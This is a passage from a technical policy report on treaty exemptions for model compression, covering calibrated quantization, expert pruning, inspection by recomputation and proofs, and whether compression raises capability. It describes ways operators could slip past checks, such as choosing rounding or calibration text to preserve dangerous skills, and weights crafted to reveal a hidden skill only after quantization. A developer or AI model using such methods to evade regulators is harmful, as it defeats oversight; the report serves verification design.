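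Calibration can use a lot of text. For models above 110 billion weights, the researchers used 12,228 samples of up to 16,384 tokens each, or at most 200 million tokens in total. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion weights per token, so calibrating it takes up to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. This is several times the earlier estimate for calibrated quantization, but the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft treaty is still nearly 800 times higher.

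The choice of calibration text strongly affects which skills a pruned model keeps. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of programming examples, coding accuracy collapsed, and several of the pruned models scored zero. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) advises engineers to calibrate on text that covers the tokens that matter for the product. An operator could instead choose text that preserves a model's most dangerous skill and discard much of the rest. Such a model would be no more capable than the original, so it would satisfy a non-increase condition.

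Some methods merge several experts into one by averaging their weights, instead of deleting experts. Lasby and colleagues explain why merging usually does more harm than deletion. Suppose the router mixes two experts 90 to 10 for one input and 10 to 90 for another. A merged expert has to use a single fixed mixture, say 50 to 50, for both. Deletion also suits a safe harbor better because every surviving expert keeps its original weights, whereas merging creates weights that were not in the reference model.

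### Rounding to a grid

Quantization usually starts from a grid of evenly spaced values. *Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in plain notation is:

new weight = s × clip(round(w / s), n, p)

Here w is the old weight and s is the step between grid values. The clip function replaces anything below n with n and anything above p with p. With four bits, the integers can run from n = −8 to p = 7. For a step of 0.1, four weights come out like this:

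| Old weight | w / s | Stored integer | New weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 1.37 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.037 |
| −0.482 | −4.82 | −5 | −0.5 | 0.018 |
| 0.049 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 0.860 | 8.60 | 7 (clipped from 9) | 0.7 | 0.160 |

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, here 0.05, but clipping can move it further, as it does with the last weight. Increasing the step to 0.125 gives 0.125, −0.5, 0 and 0.875, and reduces the largest error to 0.049. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains that a larger step reduces clipping but increases the possible rounding error.

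Software that tries both steps and keeps the better one does a kind of search that MIRI's draft might count as optimization. But the search compares the new weights only with the old ones, so it passes the test of using no data. Anyone who starts with the same weights and settings should get the same result.

### When sample text guides the rounding

Rounding each weight to the nearest grid value doesn't always give the most accurate output. Suppose a layer adds the contributions of two weights, both 0.14, and the grid step is 0.1. If both inputs are usually 1, the correct sum is 0.28. Rounding both weights to the nearest value gives 0.2, while rounding one down and the other up gives 0.3, which is closer. If the inputs are usually 1 and −1, the correct sum is 0, and rounding both down is better. Choosing between these roundings requires sample data to show what the inputs usually are.

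*Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization* describes adaptive rounding, a method that learns whether to round each weight down or up. Together, these choices can still move a trillion weights in a coordinated way. GPTQ, a widely used alternative, is less constrained. It rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it hasn't yet reached to compensate for the errors so far, so a weight may end up further from its old value than simple rounding would put it.

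These methods still differ from ordinary training in some ways. *Optimal Brain Compression* (2022) defines post-training compression as producing an accurate compressed model in one shot from a trained model and a small amount of calibration data. The standard approach works layer by layer and aims only to reproduce the old outputs. The calibration text comes without correct answers, so the software cannot check whether the model got anything right.

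A listing for calibrated quantization could turn these features into conditions. It could cap the amount of calibration text, require the operator to declare it, and require the software to optimize only for reproducing the reference model's layer outputs. It might also limit how far a weight can move. Without these conditions, someone could use nearly the same software to choose the roundings that raise an exam score.

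When the calibration data is ordinary text, the choice of data seems to matter less for quantization than for removing experts. In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), a model with 6.7 billion weights averages 57.4 percent on a set of tests. Its GPTQ versions average between 56.5 and 56.7 percent across five sources of calibration text. All five sources were ordinary text collections, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if someone picked samples to teach the model something.

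Engineers who have no suitable text can generate artificial samples from the model. This uses no outside text, but the samples still influence the rounding, so the operation belongs with the calibrated methods. The operator would have to declare how the software made the samples.

### Operations that belong in training

Quantization-aware training is a form of training, although its name and output resemble those of quantization. The software keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, uses rounded values to compute the model's answers, measures the error, and updates the high-precision copy. The model learns to work well despite the rounding, but it can also learn anything else in the training data.

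Developers can do the main training run in four-bit arithmetic. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports a final loss (the model's average prediction error) of 3.3350 with a four-bit format, against 3.3283 with the 16-bit format BF16. So a four-bit file wasn't necessarily compressed from a larger one. The list has to name operations that start from a reference model, because naming a file format would also exempt models trained from scratch in that format.

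*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) classes distillation as compression, alongside pruning and quantization, because the new model (the "student") is usually smaller than the one it imitates (the "teacher"). But the student is a separate network with its own weights, and it learns through the same repeated updates as in any other training. The student may never match the teacher, so a comparison between them could show no increase in capability even if the student went from weak to strong. Calibrated quantization also imitates a reference model, but it starts from that model's weights and stays close to them.

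Merging whole models is a harder case, because it uses no data and needs no training loop. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in a base model, 0.34 in a version fine-tuned for programming and 0.27 in a version fine-tuned for mathematics. One merging method adds both changes to the base, giving 0.30 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.31. Doing this for every weight can produce a model with both skills. Lasby and colleagues describe model merging as a way to improve quality that takes little computation, and they treat it separately from merging experts inside one model. A safe harbor for all data-free operations would include model merging. To exclude it, the rule should require that a listed operation take its weights from a single reference model.

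Pruning followed by retraining does not qualify for the list because of the retraining. Practitioners interviewed for *Model Compression in Practice* (2023) said that pruning almost always needs fine-tuning afterwards. Lasby and colleagues' results suggest that some large models can now be pruned without it, though they lose quality on some tasks. A drafter could list the pruning itself and leave the retraining under the ordinary training rules. An exemption for "recovery" training would be very hard to police, since training that restores lost skills can also add new ones.

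### Are these categories stable?

The *Six-Dimensional Taxonomy* is a useful test of the sorting above because it classifies 48 techniques for regulators and was compiled without a compression exemption in mind. It matches much of that sorting. It puts pruning and post-training quantization under "Parametric Compression", classes quantization-aware training as a training event, and gives distillation and model merging categories of their own.

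The taxonomy is unreliable about which methods need data. It separates compression methods that use no data from those that need calibration data, a distinction a safe harbor would need. But it lists GPTQ as data-free while citing the GPTQ paper for the methods that need calibration data. The method does use calibration data, and *GPTQ* (2022) reports that the samples come from the training portion of C4, a collection of web text. The taxonomy may call GPTQ data-free only in the sense that it doesn't need the model's original training data.

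The heading above "Parametric Compression" is also too broad. It describes the techniques beneath it as gradient-free, but adaptive rounding commonly uses gradients (the error signals that guide training) to decide whether to round up or down. Two programs both described as post-training quantization can therefore differ on the points that matter most for an exemption.

The compilers partly anticipate this by calling their profiles typical cases, to be replaced by a description of the actual implementation when someone documents a real deployment. A treaty list should be similarly specific. "Quantization" is too vague, and an entry should name the procedure, the inputs it may read, the target it may optimize for and the settings an operator may change.

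Operators often combine several operations, for example by deleting experts and then rounding the remaining weights. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds that the combined effect is not just the sum of the separate effects. If every operation in a chain is exact, so is the whole chain. Otherwise the final model needs its own assessment, even if each step is on the list.

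### Which version is the reference model?

All of this assumes an original model in high precision and a compressed copy made later. Some developers now release only the low-precision version. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI did the later stages of training with most weights in a format called MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight. (Each weight takes four bits, and every block of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scale factor.)

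Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says the company used quantization-aware training on the experts and ran all its published benchmarks on the four-bit version. Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests AI models independently, puts the model's size at about 594 gigabytes, compared with just over a terabyte for the earlier, eight-bit Kimi K2 Instruct. But according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, the weights stayed in full precision during training, so Moonshot at some point had a more precise copy that it didn't use for the published benchmarks.

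Suppose such a copy scores 82 on some test and the four-bit release scores 80. The developer later makes a five-bit version from the precise copy, and it scores 81. That is one point below the precise copy but one point above the release, so whether the developer can certify that capability has not risen depends on which model counts as the original.

The best reference is the version that regulators have assessed, at the precision they tested. If they tested only the four-bit release, the baseline score is 80, and the developer can't use the better copy as a reference until somebody has tested that too. To check the operation, an inspector also needs the file that the operator started from, which may be different, so the certificate should identify both.

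Inherited status doesn't automatically cover the precise copy, because that copy is the source of the release, not a derivative of it. An agreement would have to extend the controls on a release to any more precise version its developer keeps.

Later derivatives should also be compared with the assessed model, however many steps separate them. If each step could add one point to the score of the model before it, ten steps could add ten points. Research papers often use an already compressed model as their baseline. Lasby and colleagues, for example, measured their pruned versions of Kimi K2 against a four-bit version made by Red Hat. That is reasonable for comparing pruning methods, but it doesn't show how the pruned versions compare with Moonshot's original release.

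Converting a four-bit release to a higher-precision format raises fewer problems. MXFP4 scale factors are powers of two, so software can normally convert the weights to BF16 exactly. Other four-bit formats use scale factors with more digits, so the product of integer and scale may not fit exactly in BF16, although it will usually fit in FP32.

The table applies both questions to each operation, with the added requirement of a single reference model.

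| Operation | Exactly the same function? | Uses data? | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights bit for bit into another layout | Yes | No | List, if templates and settings stay the same |
| Widening BF16 to FP32 | Yes | No | List, on the same condition |
| Converting BF16 to FP16 | Only if every weight fits | No | List as exact if converting back restores every weight; otherwise treat as rounding |
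| Entropy coding, such as DFloat11 | Yes | No | List |
| Removing units proven inactive | Yes, for the stated inputs | Only to save time | List, with the proof |
| Magnitude pruning | No | No | List, subject to non-increase |
| Plain rounding | No | No | List with fixed settings, subject to non-increase |
| Calibrated quantization | No | Yes | List named procedures with declared data, subject to non-increase |
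| Deleting experts scored on sample text | No | Yes | List named procedures with declared data, subject to non-increase |
| Merging experts within one model | No | Usually | Leave off at first, because it writes new weights |
| Merging several models | No | Not directly, but it imports other models' training | Exclude |
| Quantization-aware training | No | Yes | Regulate as training |
| Distillation | No | Yes | Regulate as training |
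| Pruning followed by retraining | No | Yes | List the pruning at most; regulate the retraining as training |

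## Can an inspector check the operation itself?

An inspector can check a listed operation by repeating it. The operator provides the original weights, the exact recipe and the finished file, and the inspector applies the recipe to the original weights and compares the result with the file. This recomputation check requires no benchmarks. For plain rounding, it takes little compute and can be exact. It gets harder when the operation leaves more choices to the software, or when the operator wants to keep the weights secret.

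### Repeating plain rounding

The check relies on cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that identify files. In practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash, so an operator who publishes a file's hash commits to that file without revealing it.

For plain rounding, the check could go like this:

1. When regulators assess the reference model, they record the hash of its weights.
2. The operator declares the recipe: the software version, the number of bits for each part of the model, the formula for the step between grid values, and the treatment of ties and out-of-range weights.
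3. The operator rounds the weights and submits the hash of the new file.
4. The inspector hashes the original weights and confirms that the result matches the recorded hash.
5. The inspector runs the recipe on those weights, hashes the output and compares it with the hash that the operator submitted.

If the hashes in the last step match, the two files are identical. If they don't, the inspector has to compare the files themselves, because hashes don't show how much the files differ.

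Plain rounding also allows a simpler check that doesn't use the operator's software. Each new weight must be the grid value nearest to the old one, so it can differ by at most half a step unless the old weight lies beyond the end of the grid. Suppose the old weights are 0.137, −0.482, 0.049 and 0.860, the step is 0.125, and the operator submits 0.125, −0.5, 0.125 and 0.875. The third weight moved by 0.076, which is more than half a step (0.0625), while the others moved by less than 0.02. The nearest grid value to the third weight was 0, so the operator didn't use plain rounding.

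This check takes one subtraction and one comparison per weight, and reading the files takes longer than the arithmetic. At 5 gigabytes per second, an inspector could read the 2,000-gigabyte original of a trillion-weight model in about seven minutes.

The recipe has to specify how to round ties. A weight of 0.0625 is exactly halfway between 0 and 0.125, so either value passes the half-step test. BF16 weights have only eight significant binary digits, which makes exact ties fairly likely on some grids. If one weight in a thousand is a tie, a trillion-weight model has a billion ties.

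The recipe also has to fix the quantization step size. In MXFP4, the shared scale factors that set it take up 31 gigabytes for a trillion weights, and an operator who could choose them freely would have a lot of influence over the result. A fixed formula, such as the largest absolute value in the block divided by 7, removes that influence.

### One free bit per weight

Many quantization methods may round a weight either up or down, whichever works better. Each weight then carries one free bit:

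10^12 weights × 1 bit = 10^12 bits = 125 gigabytes

That is enough space to store a separate four-bit model with 250 billion weights. It is an upper limit on the information an operator could put into the choices, not an estimate of how much more capable the model could become. Most combinations would only make the model worse. But an inspector who checked only that each weight had moved to one of its two neighbors on the grid would accept about 2^(10^12) files. An inspector who checked that each weight had moved to the nearest value would accept only one, provided the recipe specifies how to round ties.

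In *Up or Down?*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) showed early on how much these choices matter. They rounded the weights in the first layer of ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, to four bits. When they rounded every weight to its nearest value, the network classified 52.29 percent of test images correctly. They then tried 100 random combinations of rounding up and down, of which 48 beat nearest rounding and the best reached 63.06 percent.

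Picking the best of 100 roundings takes fewer than seven bits of information, so even a little discretion in how to round can greatly change the damage. But this only recovered accuracy lost to rounding, so the experiment doesn't show that a rounded network can outperform its original.

Nagel and colleagues then replaced the random trials with adaptive rounding (AdaRound). AdaRound gives each weight a number between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up), tunes these numbers on a small set of unlabeled images, and gradually pushes each one to 0 or 1. At four bits, this kept ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50 within 1 percent of their original accuracy.

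GPTQ, which followed in 2022, gives the software even more freedom because it can move a weight past the two nearest values the compressed format allows. An inspector can't tell from individual weights whether someone ran such a method honestly, and has to repeat the whole computation with the same calibration text.

Deleting experts leaves much less room for choice. Recording which 192 of 384 experts to keep takes about 379 bits per layer, or less than 3 kilobytes for a model with 60 such layers. The inspector can also confirm that every surviving weight is unchanged.

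### When two machines disagree

Repeating a computation works as a check only if an honest repetition gives the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested this on models in GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on personal computers. Users typically produce GGUF files with a program called llama.cpp. Of 198 popular repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, none recorded everything a checker would need, and only 19 named the version of llama.cpp.

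Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files made from four models with 0.8 to 7 billion weights. Using only the information on the models' web pages, they reproduced one. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs.

One missing detail was the precision of each part of the model. The publisher had labeled some files as four-bit but had kept certain parts at higher precision. The other missing detail was a compiler setting for sums of the form a × b + c. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others combine the two operations and round once. On a machine that keeps two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4 comes to 0 with two roundings, because 1.44 becomes 1.4, and to 0.04 with one. When software is searching for the best step for a block of weights, such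 a small difference can change which step it chooses and therefore the stored values.

In the main comparison between an Apple computer and an x86 machine, plain eight-bit rounding produced identical files. Three formats that search for the best step produced different files until Liu and Tsai switched off the combined operation. In the one format they tested for quality, switching it off raised the model's prediction error by 0.06 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not switch the operation off by default.

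The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp, which compiled differently depending on the machine's processor. Liu and Tsai tried six setups, and the best reproduced only half of the file's 339 tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up a model). Operators therefore need to record their setup when they compress a model, because it may be impossible to work out later.

An inspector could accept near matches instead. But Liu and Tsai estimate that, for one four-bit model, a tolerance wide enough to allow for ordinary differences between machines could also hide deliberate edits to nearly 0.2 percent of the weights.

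These results come from small models and a program that quantizes on ordinary processors. Liu and Tsai did not test methods that run on graphics chips, such as GPTQ, and suggest these may need a different kind of check.

### What the operator has to declare

For calibrated methods, the operator also has to declare the calibration text and any random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's "random" choices, such as which passages to sample. To stop operators from trying many seeds and keeping the best result, the rule could require them to derive the seed from the hash of the original weights.

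Even with the right text, an inspector may not be able to reproduce the operation exactly. For one model, Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the calibration statistics, which measure how much each weight matters. They used the same text and the same version of the program, but none of the 186 sets of statistics matched exactly. The typical difference was 0.0055 percent, yet the differences changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

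The operator therefore has to hand over the statistics as well, and the inspector has to use that file. The operator could have altered the statistics, but the inspector can limit the size of any change by recomputing them and rejecting a file that differs by more than a small amount.

| Operation | What the operator declares | What the inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit conversion or widening to FP32 | Software version | Converting back restores every bit |
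| Lossless compression | Decompression software | Decompressing restores every bit |
| Magnitude pruning | Share of weights removed; rule for ties | No removed weight was larger than one that stayed; the rest are unchanged |
| Plain rounding | Grid, step formula and rule for ties | Each new weight is the nearest grid value |
| Rounding with a search for the best step | Grid, search procedure, software version and compiler settings | An exact repetition on a matching setup |
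| Calibrated quantization | Full recipe and setup, calibration text, seeds and statistics | An exact repetition where the setup allows it; the statistics only approximately |
| Deleting experts | Calibration text, seeds and each expert's score | Surviving weights exactly; the scores approximately |

### Establishing which file is the original

A matching hash shows that the inspector has the file somebody registered, which may not be the model that regulators assessed. If a developer secretly trained an approved model further, registered the result as the original and then rounded it exactly as declared, every check would pass. To prevent this, regulators should record the hash themselves while they test the model, or rely on a public record from before the extra training.

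People who compress a downloaded model often convert it to another format first, which adds a step for an inspector to trace. Liu and Tsai tested this step for one model by converting the developer's release on their own machine, and their output matched the publisher's 16-bit file bit for bit. An inspector who can do the same can trace a compressed file back to the developer's release.

The operator also has to keep the original 16-bit weights until the inspector has finished, because the inspector needs them to repeat the operation. A developer might want to delete them earlier to save space or make theft less likely.

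### Checking secret weights

If the weights are public, anyone can do the recomputation. A company with secret weights won't want to give a foreign inspector a copy.

For plain rounding, the company could reveal only a small sample. It would commit to both files with Merkle trees, which hash small blocks of a file and then repeatedly hash the hashes together until one remains. As *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains, the owner can later reveal the value at one position and prove that it is the committed one, without revealing the rest. The inspector picks blocks at random and checks the rounding in each. If 1 percent of the blocks break the rule, the chance that 300 random blocks include at least one of them is:

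1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

With 256 weights per block, the inspector sees 76,800 weights out of a trillion. Sampling is much less likely to catch small changes. If the operator has altered a single block, the inspector has to open 95 percent of the file for the same chance of finding it.

Otherwise the inspector needs a secure place to work with the complete weights. Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for something similar, and its checks include rerunning declared workloads. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the article requires the chips to be switched off. However, it applies to large clusters of AI chips, and llama.cpp quantizes on ordinary processors, so the operation might never appear in those chips' records. A safe harbor would have to make operators declare the compressed file, whatever machine they made it on.

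Scher and Thiergart describe rerunning part of the declared work in a data center that all parties trust not to leak, and call this "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list small trusted clusters among the things that somebody still has to build. They have in mind workloads that occupy thousands of chips for months. Checking plain rounding is far less demanding. One ordinary computer with a few terabytes of storage and no network connection could do it inside the company's own building, and inspectors could leave the computer there afterwards.

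*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data center. An inspector could later pick records at random and have a secure facility examine the data behind them. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The device's records might also help show that the file that left the building was the certified one. So far the device is only a design, and the paper leaves to others the problem of repeating computations exactly.

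Hardware attestation would let an inspector rely on a signed record instead of repeating the operation. A protected part of a chip runs the quantization program and signs a record of which program it ran on which files. This would suit methods whose results differ between machines, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states, and Baker and colleagues expect that insecure chips may need replacing. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey's conclusion that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Attestation may be good enough for a national regulator, but rival states have little reason to rely on it yet.

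### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For compression, the operator would prove that some set of weights has the registered hash and that rounding those weights by the declared formula produces the submitted file. The inspector would need neither the weights nor a trusted chip.

Researchers have developed relevant pieces. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs about training that keep the weights secret and show the auditor only a commitment to them. When a proof compares two states of a model, a reference checkpoint stays secret too. *VeriLoRA* (2025) includes a proof that each rounding error lies within half a grid step, which is the nearest-value check in zero-knowledge form. The proof covers values that arise during a computation, but checking stored weights would need much the same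 arithmetic.

These proofs work with whole numbers. According to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), software first quantizes the model, and the proof covers the quantized version. Unless that conversion is exact, a proof about compression would concern slightly different weights from the ones regulators assessed.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents a prototype that proves a new model differs from a committed original only in permitted ways. For GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights, making the proof took 6.2 minutes on one processor core and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take about five weeks on one core, or under an hour on a thousand. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so real times could differ.

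This speed depends on the changes having a simple form. The system can prove that only a few weights changed, that the changes follow a compact pattern, or that their total size (the square root of the sum of their squares) is below a limit. Four-bit rounding changes nearly every weight and follows no compact pattern, so only the size limit could apply. But rounding one of GPT-2's larger matrices to a grid with a step of 0.1 produces a total change of about 44. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, fine-tuning changed the matrices subject to this limit by only 0.3 to 2.9. Any limit high enough to allow the rounding would also allow the fine-tuning.

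General-purpose proof systems could verify the rounding rule itself, but they are much slower. Shang and colleagues report that one such system needs about 11 hours to prove even a size limit for a single block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights. A trillion-weight model contains about 60,000 blocks of that size, so the proof would take one machine about 75 years. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports proofs up to six times as fast as those of an earlier general-purpose system, but they are proofs of inference, not rounding. For today's largest models, an inspector with a secure computer is far more realistic.

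### What a matching file leaves open

A successful check establishes that the operator applied a particular operation to particular weights, but it doesn't measure what the resulting model can do. Shang and colleagues say the same of their proofs, which limit how the weights change but not how the model behaves. This hardly matters for an exact conversion, because the new file computes the same function. But rounding or pruning might occasionally produce a more capable model even when the operator follows the procedure, and the check wouldn't detect this.

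The inspector also has to take the original weights as given. Liu and Tsai point to earlier research in which a publisher prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. The quantization is done correctly, so the recomputed file matches. A developer might be able to use the same method to hide a skill from regulators who test only the full-precision model, and a correctly certified quantization would then bring it out.

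## Can compression make a model more capable?

The safe harbor assumes that rounding and pruning rarely make a model more capable. Most measurements support this. Compression usually reduces ability slightly, and most apparent gains are no larger than the noise in the tests. But researchers have raised some scores considerably by deleting parts of a model, and rounding can bring back knowledge that a developer deliberately removed. Rounding can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, which a test of ability would miss.

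### Eight-bit and four-bit models

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They tested two eight-bit formats that round both the weights and the intermediate results passed between layers, and a four-bit format that uses GPTQ to round only the weights. The table gives average scores on an older set of academic tests and a newer, harder set.

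| Model size and tests | 16-bit original | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, older tests | 74.06 | 73.55 | 74.29 | 73.11 |
| 70 billion, older tests | 84.40 | 84.16 | 84.29 | 84.00 |
| 405 billion, older tests | 86.79 | 86.89 | 86.20 | 86.78 |
| 8 billion, harder tests | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| 70 billion, harder tests | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
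| 405 billion, harder tests | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

The four-bit versions lose about a point or less, and their programming scores also change little. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 79.7 to 80.5 at four bits, while the largest model fell from 86.8 to 85.1.

Compression lowered scores slightly more on long documents. On RULER, which tests how well a model uses texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the four-bit versions of the two smaller models lost 1.7 and 1.1 points. These are averages over all lengths, so the loss on the longest texts could be larger. Kurtić and colleagues didn't have the resources to run this test on the 405-billion-parameter model.

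They also compressed six models trained to reason step by step. At four bits, the average score of the smallest model (1.5 billion weights) fell from 50.0 to 46.8, while that of a model with 32 billion weights fell only from 76.3 to 75.9.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the compression method and its settings. An earlier study had found that the 405-billion-parameter model scored 10 points lower on the harder tests with eight-bit integer rounding than with the floating-point format. With better settings, Kurtić and colleagues cut the gap to 0.7 points. They also compared GPTQ with AWQ, another calibrated four-bit method. The two were nearly tied on academic tests, but on chat and coding the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3 with GPTQ and 49.4 with AWQ, compared with 53.7 for the original.

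### Deleting half of a model's experts

Pruning is a more drastic change. Lasby and colleagues used their REAP method to delete a quarter or half of the experts from two very large models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder (480 billion weights) and a four-bit version of Kimi K2. SWE-bench Verified, in the table below, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. Multi-turn tool use tests whether it can call the right software functions over a long exchange with a user.

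| Model | Short coding problems | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-turn tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, all experts | 63.6 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| A quarter removed | 62.4 | 54.0 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| Half removed | 61.9 | 52.2 | 37.1 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2, all experts | 63.1 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
| A quarter removed | 64.0 | 58.0 | 26.3 | 77.3 |
| Half removed | 62.4 | 57.6 | 16.4 | 64.3 |

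Kimi K2 kept its programming skill after half its experts were pruned, but it lost more than half its score on multi-turn tool use. The calibration text may partly explain this, since it included code and records of software agents at work. But it also included examples of function calls, and the multi-turn tool use score still fell. An inspector who tested only programming would conclude that pruning had hardly affected the model.

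Kimi K2 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified after pruning, but this is weak evidence that it became more capable. Its score rose from 55.4% to 58.0%, which is 13 more fixes on a test of 500 bugs, and Lasby and colleagues pruned each of the large models only once. Another pruned model, GLM-4.5-Air, gained 3.8 points on one coding test and lost 2.7 on another.

How an engineer picks the experts to delete matters more than how many are deleted. After REAP removed a quarter of Kimi K2's experts, the model fixed 58 percent of the bugs. When Lasby and colleagues instead deleted the experts that the router used least often, it fixed none. REAP itself can be run in different ways. *Prune, Don't Merge* describes running it layer by layer, so that each layer's scores reflect the damage already done to earlier layers, while a paper on a rival method reports scoring all the layers in a single pass.

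### Why a steady score can hide changed answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, define a "flip" as an answer that compression changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy on seven tests changed by at most 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped.

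Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. This is because a model's wrong answers have a smaller probability lead over the next option, so small rounding errors overturn them more often. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 2 70B's top option leads the runner-up by an average probability of 0.758 when the model is right and 0.434 when it is wrong. With one four-bit method, the model changed 5.0 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

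Suppose a model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before compression. Afterwards, it gets 30 of those 600 wrong and changes its answers to 53 of the questions it had missed. If the new answers were random, about a third would be correct, but Dutta and colleagues find that the share is typically higher. If half are correct, the model gains about 26 right answers and its score falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

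Fewer answers flip in larger models and on easier questions. On a trivia test, 2 to 4 percent of answers flipped, compared with 12 to 30 percent on a set of math word problems. Pruning also causes flips. Removing more weights or layers from Llama 2 13B steadily increased the number of flips, while its accuracy on MMLU stayed almost constant.

Most of the newly right answers are close calls, and many other small disturbances would also have produced some. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes later work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the changed answers beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the software that runs it or grouping the questions differently. So a dozen new right answers on chemistry questions don't show that a model has learned chemistry. How many would be enough depends on the statistics of the test.

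Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting the distance between the two models' output probabilities (the KL divergence) alongside accuracy. In their data, this distance closely follows the number of flips. But *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the distance tracks how much two models disagree, not which of them is right more often. A very small distance would reassure an inspector because it leaves little room for capability to change in either direction, but a large one is not evidence that capability has risen.

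### Raising a score by deleting part of a matrix

The clearest gains come from an operation close to pruning. Layers store their weights in matrices, and any matrix is a sum of simple components that software can rank by strength. For example, the matrix with rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) is the sum of a strong component whose rows are both (5, 5) and a weak one with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Dropping the weak component changes each entry by 0.5.

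This can save a lot of space on a large matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights and has up to 4,096 components. Storing only the strongest 41 components takes about 336,000 numbers.

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) applied this to selected matrices and named the method LASER. The accuracy of GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion weights, rose from 13.1 to 24.0 percent on CounterFact, a set of factual questions. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights rose from 44.8 to 63.4 percent on a reasoning test. Across three models and eight tests, accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations, with a median change of 3.7 points.

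Sharma and colleagues used 20 percent of each test's questions, with the correct answers, to search for the best matrix to trim and how much to remove. They then measured accuracy on the other 80 percent, so these gains aren't just luck. But they repeated the search for every model and test, so each modified model suits one task. GPT-J also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Some of the largest gains may not reflect better reasoning. Llama 2's 18.6-point gain came on a test of whether one statement follows from another, where each question has only two possible answers. Before trimming, GPT-J and a third model, RoBERTa, both scored exactly 37.1 percent, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question. A model that always gave the opposite answer would score 62.9 percent, almost the same as Llama 2's 63.4 percent after trimming.

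The factual gains look more genuine. On questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after trimming, the untrimmed model had often given a word such as "the" or "of". Most of the recovered facts were rare in its training data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the weak components had added noise that masked weakly stored facts. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a compatible explanation, that before trimming, the affected layers promoted words that commonly follow the previous word, at the expense of the answer the context calls for.

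LASER added no facts to the model, but a regulator who tested GPT-J before and after would still see its score on CounterFact almost double. The single-matrix search covered 27 layers with two main candidates in each, so with ten possible amounts to remove it had 540 options. Choosing one of them takes only about nine bits of information, but that was enough to bring out knowledge the model already had. A safe harbor therefore has to fix the settings in advance, however few there are, and define pruning narrowly enough to exclude LASER.

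### How rounding brings back deleted knowledge

Developers sometimes want a finished model to forget something, such as a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. Unlearning is further training that makes the model less likely to reproduce the unwanted material. Most methods are also meant to preserve the model's other abilities, so they change the weights as little as possible.

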